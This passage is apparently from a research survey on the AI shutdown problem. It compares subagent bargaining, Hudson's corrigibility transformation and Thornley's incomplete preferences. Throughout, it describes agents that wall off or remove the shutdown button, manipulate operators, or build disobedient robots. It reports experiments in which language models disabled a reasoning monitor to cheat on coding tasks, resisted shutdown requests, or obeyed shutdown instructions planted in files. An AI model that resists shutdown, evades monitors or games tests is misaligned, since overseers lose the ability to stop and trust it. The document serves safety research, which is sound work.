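The proposal doesn't specify how the subagents negotiate. Four days later, A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tried the best-known rule, Nash bargaining, which picks the option with the highest product of the two subagents' utilities. Both utilities range from 0 to 1, and U_S is 0 if the agent disobeys a press of the shutdown button. Disobeying therefore makes the product 0, so the agent always shuts down when told to.

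The agent still tries to influence the button. Suppose U_N is 0.8 if the agent works through both steps and 0.3 if it stops after the first, and U_S is 1 both for a proper shutdown and when nobody presses the button. The agent then gets 0.3 if the button is pressed and 0.8 if it isn't, so it will give up some production to avoid a press. If U_S without a press is lowered to 0.25, the agent gets only 0.2 when nobody presses, so it will give up some production to cause a press. The agent is indifferent only when U_S without a press is 0.375, and the required value changes with the agent's prospects, as the constant c did in the 2015 model.

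A.H. did not intend this as a refutation and admitted not fully understanding the counterfactual part of the proposal. Wentworth replied that the main missing piece was the do() operations, which remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

He appears to be right. Nash's rule in its usual form multiplies the two sides' gains over the default. Using the table's two do() columns, the product is (9.9 − 2) × (6 − 5) = 7.9 for the obedient robots and 6.9 for the same robots with lobbying. Neither product depends on the probability of a press. However, the plan that walls up the button room scores highest, at 7.95.

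### More time steps, more vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell would use one subagent for each time step at which the first press could come, and one for the case where it never comes, so that people can press the button at any time. A run of 25 steps therefore needs 26 subagents. The subagent for time T maximises shutdown utility under do(no press before T, press at T). The same bets pass control to the subagent whose case occurs.

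Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the method to other instructions by adding a subagent for every sequence of commands people might give. A commenter objected that the number of subagents able to veto a plan would grow exponentially with the number of commands. Ten yes-or-no commands make 1,024 sequences. If each subagent had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, 26 subagents would block it about 23% of the time, and 1,024 would block it almost every time. The commenter still thought the design might plausibly solve the shutdown problem itself.

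Thornley asked whether the vetoes would rule out long-term investment. In his example, the default yields 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at the first step and 10 at every later step. A subagent certain that shutdown will come at the second step expects only the loss of 1, so it vetoes the investment. Wentworth answered that this depends on the shutdown utility function, which need not include those payoffs.

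This reply works for the example because U_S need not depend on profits. It helps less with investments that make a factory harder to stop. A second furnace may double production but add an hour to any safe shutdown, and a subagent that cares only about shutdown will veto it unless it gets something in return.

### Choosing a default

Doing nothing is the obvious default, since it is unlikely to do much harm. But a subagent that wants the agent to shut down may find no plan better than that default, and so veto every plan. Wentworth and Lorell list this first among the new problems their design creates. The awkward old production line in the table avoids the problem because it gives the shutdown subagent something to improve.

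A reader suggested adding an action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent one extra point. The default would no longer be that subagent's favourite, but the subagent would still veto any productive plan that scored below the default. To get cars built, designers would have to attach the bonus to productive plans, and they would again be choosing an exchange rate, because the size of the bonus would determine how much damage to U_S the subagent accepts.

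Another commenter pointed out that a subagent can also use its veto as a threat, announcing that it will block everything unless it gets a larger share, so a designer can't simply give most of the bargaining power to the normal subagent. The commenter considered making vetoes succeed only some of the time, but thought this would break other parts of the design without removing the threats. Giving each subagent fixed beliefs about how the other will respond might discourage threats, though those beliefs would sometimes be false. If a subagent carries out its threat, the agent takes the default action, so threats can make the agent useless but not more dangerous than its default. That holds only while the subagents keep to negotiation, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to stop one from bypassing it and acting on its own.

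### Nobody guards the button

Walling up the button room is the best plan in the table that no subagent vetoes. It frees some storage space, and do() sets the button's position whether or not anyone can reach it. Wentworth confirmed in the comments that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing the button. He and Lorell also state that the agent wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

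The agent does care about reading the button correctly. Each subagent has bet everything on the button's position and is sure of winning, so each regards a faulty reading as a risk. Wentworth takes this as a reason to expect the agent to tamper with the signal only to make it more accurate. But people can cause faulty readings by cutting wires or standing in front of a camera, so a commenter expected both subagents to want the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans inside.

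*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a simpler agent of the same kind. The agent will accept a small loss to learn whether the button is down, but it ignores a hand moving towards the button and won't avoid stepping on the button itself.

A variant in *Stop button* moves the intervention from the button to a human's attempt to press it. Walls around the button room can then make an attempt fail, so an agent that U_S penalises for failed attempts has a reason to leave the door open. The agent still has no reason to tell people when they ought to try, because the intervention now determines whether they try.

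## Goals that accept updates and preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

The designs so far adjust how much the agent values a press of the shutdown button, or how much weight it gives to the case where the button is pressed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, then rewards it for not refusing. Thornley trains agents to have no preference about when they are shut down.

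### A refusal the agent is paid not to use

Hudson treats shutdown as an update that changes the agent's goal to shutting down at once, and counts only updates that arrive through channels the designers have approved. By this definition, a goal is corrigible if, in every situation, the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if such updates were certain to leave its goal unchanged. An agent that accepts a loss to unplug its off-switch fails the test, because it would have no reason to do so if updates could not change its goal.

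The transformation turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. Along with each action a, the agent chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives during it, and refusing is free. Its reward is then

Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it refuses them

Q(a, refuse) is the total discounted reward, measured by the original goal, that the agent predicts it would get if it took action a, refused updates and kept that goal. The agent receives this amount even when it accepts updates. The bonus δ is small and fixed. The agent maximizes only the reward for the present step, so future rewards affect its choices only through Q.

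Suppose the factory agent can make 10 cars, people are about to stop it, and unplugging the off-switch would use up one car's worth of work. Let δ be 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

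The original goal favours working and refusing updates, whereas the transformed goal favours working and accepting them, so the agent stops when told to. It gains nothing by unplugging the switch, because its predicted reward is already calculated as if the update fails. It also has no reason to provoke an update, since it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

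Holtman's f_c also gave the agent the reward it would have earned by keeping its old goal, but did so when the button was pressed. Hudson's agent can receive its reward between choosing an action and carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal comes too late to raise the reward. The formula also values the gamble with the button-pressing arm at its true 6 cars. The agent can refuse whether it wins or loses, so refusing gives it no information about its luck.

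### The price of a free refusal

Two of Hudson's assumptions resemble Holtman's C2 and C3. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself, and the world must respond in the same way whichever goal the agent has. Interfering with updates must also use resources, because the agent is indifferent to blocking them when doing so takes none.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent loses nothing by refusing. Hudson's agent predicts its reward as if it will refuse, so in Taylor's example of the operator with explosives, it too gives up a car to manipulate the operator. This behaviour even meets the definition of corrigibility, because the agent would have the same reason to manipulate the operator if its goal were certain to survive. People would have to leave a refusing agent alone to rule this case out.

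The agent also plans as though no update will ever take effect. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation does not make the agent keep people informed or ensure that shutdown does no harm, and proposes adding both requirements to the original goal. That goal would have to reward being ready for shutdown at each step, as Holtman's g_c does. A reward for a clean shutdown would have no effect, because the agent plans as though shutdown never happens.

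Hudson extends the power of refusal to created agents. An update to any created agent needs the approval of that agent and of every agent before it in the chain, and the main agent makes its prediction on the assumption that it refuses on behalf of them all. Robots that obey the stop signal therefore keep working in the prediction, and the agent doesn't value them less for obeying. They may still be harder to build. If building them reduces output by a tenth of a car, a penalty above 0.1 for building disobedient robots is enough to make the agent choose obedient ones. Nothing in the formula cancels this penalty, as the 2015 correction term did.

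This also removes the incentive to delay the button press that Holtman's agent had because of the ten obedient machines. But designers have to list every action that creates a disobedient agent, and Hudson warns that the main agent will give up as much utility as the penalty would take away to find a way of creating one that isn't on the list. Designers also have to build a working mechanism that lets one agent block the shutdown of a whole fleet, which is worrying if that agent's training may have gone wrong.

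### Gridworlds and a coding test

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks moving around a grid. In the first experiment, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, each of which shut it down with a probability of 90%. One tile stood for a proper shutdown command and the other for an improper one, and a button could disable each. The agent was supposed to disable only the improper tile. Hudson trained five versions 64 times each, with these results when both tiles were active:

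| Version | Accepted proper shutdown | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |
| Ordinary training | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse shutdown | 0% | 63% |

The proper signal came only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the most one could expect. The agents that could not refuse learned to disable the tile, which free refusal is meant to make pointless. With both tiles switched off, the transformed agents reached the goal in every run.

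In the second experiment, the agent collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Transformed agents had acceptance rates of 95% to 98%, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for agents trained ordinarily. Agents given a large reward for being updated nearly matched the transformed agents where fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but their acceptance rate fell to 74% where it was scarce.

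Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor reading their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 did so on 87.5% of problems, GLM-5-Turbo on all of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 32.8%. A prompt telling them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but without doing so, cut these rates to 3.1% for Kimi and 0% for the other two. Kimi's attempts to disguise its reasoning fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. This is weaker evidence than the gridworld results, because Hudson explicitly told the models in the prompt to leave the monitor on and did not train them on the transformed reward.

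Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, awarded Hudson $14,000 for this work. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) calls it "perhaps the most clear advance" of the past year, though he considers none of the year's publications a huge leap. That assessment seems fair, since Hudson's proposal removes a motive that made earlier designs fail but requires a refusal that is both real and free of consequences.

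### Why Thornley gives up complete preferences

Thornley's 2024 theorems concern an agent that can prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. The first theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, that it favours higher chances of better outcomes, and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. It also assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will cause a press if its preference is the reverse.

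The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. If its preferences are complete, a lack of preference works like a tie, which any small improvement to either outcome will break. This is why the constant c in the 2015 model had to be exactly 10.

Thornley proposes training agents that still lack a preference after such improvements. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer a short trajectory with 11 cars to an equally short one with 10, yet have no preference between either of these and a long trajectory with 20. An ordinary utility function cannot represent this, because both short trajectories would need the same utility as the long one, and therefore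 the same utility as each other.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

In practice, an agent chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose shutdown may come after one, two or three steps, and at the start the agent can use the work needed to make one car to make an early press of the shutdown button less likely.

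| Shutdown after | Cars if it leaves the button alone | Probability | Cars if it resists | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Step 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.8 |

An ordinary maximiser expects 13 cars if it leaves the button alone and 26 if it resists, so it resists. Thornley's agent ignores the probability columns. Resisting would leave it with one fewer car at every length, so it does not resist, whatever weight it gives to each length. For the same reason, it would not give up cars to have the button pressed earlier.

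The argument holds whatever the agent wants from lives of a given length, even if it wants only paperclips, so it meets Carey's demand that the safeguard hold when the goal is wrong. But the argument covers only interference that sets back the agent's goal. If walling up the button room frees some storage space and yields slightly more cars at every length, this agent builds the wall too. It also builds the disobedient assembly robots, which make an extra tenth of a car at every length, unless its other preferences give it a reason not to.

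### Training an agent to choose at random

Standard reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. To get random choices, Thornley and his co-authors put an agent through a series of short runs and lower its reward each time it repeats the length of an earlier run. The agent can't observe or remember those earlier lengths, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to randomise.

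In the researchers' gridworlds, agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The researchers score how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available run lengths, using −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. A usefulness score compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Thornley reports that the method worked well on simple agents. Cullen and colleagues have since applied it to deep reinforcement learning agents in gridworlds, and according to Thorstad, these agents reached nearly the best possible scores on both measures.

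One objection is that an agent trained to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths will also resist shutdown at random. Thornley's answer relies on the difference between trajectories and lotteries over them. An agent in the real world can rarely rule out any length, so resisting shutdown usually just shifts probability between lengths that were already possible, and the agent won't give anything up to do that. The answer is less convincing when the agent must shut itself down, because stopping and continuing may then be options of different lengths, and an agent with no preference between them picks at random.

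Incomplete preferences also expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off. For example, it might trade a long life with 20 cars for a short one with 10, and then trade that for a long life with 19. An agent that foresaw this could decide to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing the last trade because it started with something better. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect present choices, but for engineering purposes it is enough that an agent can do so.

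### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while a neutral agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins. Both count as fully useful, because the score compares an agent only with the best it could do at the length it chose. He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that this isn't usefulness in the everyday sense. When the agent can lengthen its run only by blocking a shutdown, desideratum 2 requires it to give up the extra coins. The objection is stronger if a flat battery also counts as the end of a trajectory, because the agent then has no reason to spend anything on recharging.

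Hudson objects that very unlikely events can dominate the choices of an agent with Thornley's design. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a short life and a long one. A sure plan yields 10 cars in either case. A gamble yields 30 cars with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, and the agent can add an arm that presses the shutdown button if it loses. With the arm, a long life means the agent won 30 cars and a short life means it won none, for an average of 15. The agent therefore takes the gamble, and 99 times out of 100 it gets nothing and causes its own shutdown. This is managing the news again, and it happens because a lottery specifies only how likely each trajectory is, so the value at each length is an ordinary conditional expectation. Setting the length by do() would remove the incentive but bring back the problem of operators with explosives.

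Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's theorem describes the situation people fear. He narrows the shutdown problem to cases where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe and somebody has asked it to stop. The theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked, and a request can change what it does. Thorstad's dog, for example, prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when asked. A request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that respects human wishes won't treat defying a request as equivalent to honouring it. Thorstad accepts that this argument doesn't apply to an agent indifferent to human wishes, but thinks anyone predicting catastrophe must show why agents would be so indifferent. Neither this argument nor his point about agents with many goals helps when respect for human wishes is what went wrong.

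Other designs change the order of the requirements or remove one. Aran Nayebi, and separately Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, give shutdown strict priority over the task, so the agent would give up any number of cars for robots that obey. But a tiny gain in the chance of a proper shutdown also outweighs any number of cars, so the task affects the agent's choices only where the shutdown score is capped or too coarse to register such gains. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson abandon desideratum 3 and propose an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. People can get it to do a task by offering shutdown as the reward. An agent that escaped their control would probably switch itself off, but one that could not reach the switch might threaten people until they shut it down.

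### How current models respond to a request to stop

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling them that this instruction overrode all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In later tests by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining to three leading models how to shut down eliminated their resistance. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear requests.

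Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this more directly by letting agents check a cryptographic signature on each request. In separate runs where agents had no way to check, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of terminal tasks, and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Doubt about who is asking therefore seems to explain much of the non-compliance, but not all of it. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was genuine. One model treated a token-budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to finish faster.

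The researchers also hid shutdown requests in files that the agents read, which the agents should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never. Without signatures, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with planted ones. Hudson's proofs assume that proper signals have already been distinguished from improper ones, which these agents often failed to do.
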